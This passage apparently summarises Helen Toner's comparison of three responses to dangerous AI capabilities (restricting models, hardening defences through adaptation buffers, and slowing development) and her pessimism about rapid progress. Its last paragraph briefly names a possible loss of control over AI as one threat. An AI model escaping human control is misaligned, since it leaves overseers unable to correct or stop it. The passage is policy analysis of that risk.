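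Restricting a model appeals largely because a single company can do it immediately. Hardening takes far more people, but it is the only one of the three responses that still protects the public after everyone has the model. Slowing development requires the agreement that is hardest to reach, and no other response deals directly with what happens inside the laboratories.

Very fast progress would weaken all three. New capabilities would arrive before defenders had dealt with the earlier ones, and each company would have more to lose by waiting for the others. Toner considered a future in which several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and a possible loss of control. Even with good use of adaptation buffers, she wrote, "I don't particularly like our chances."
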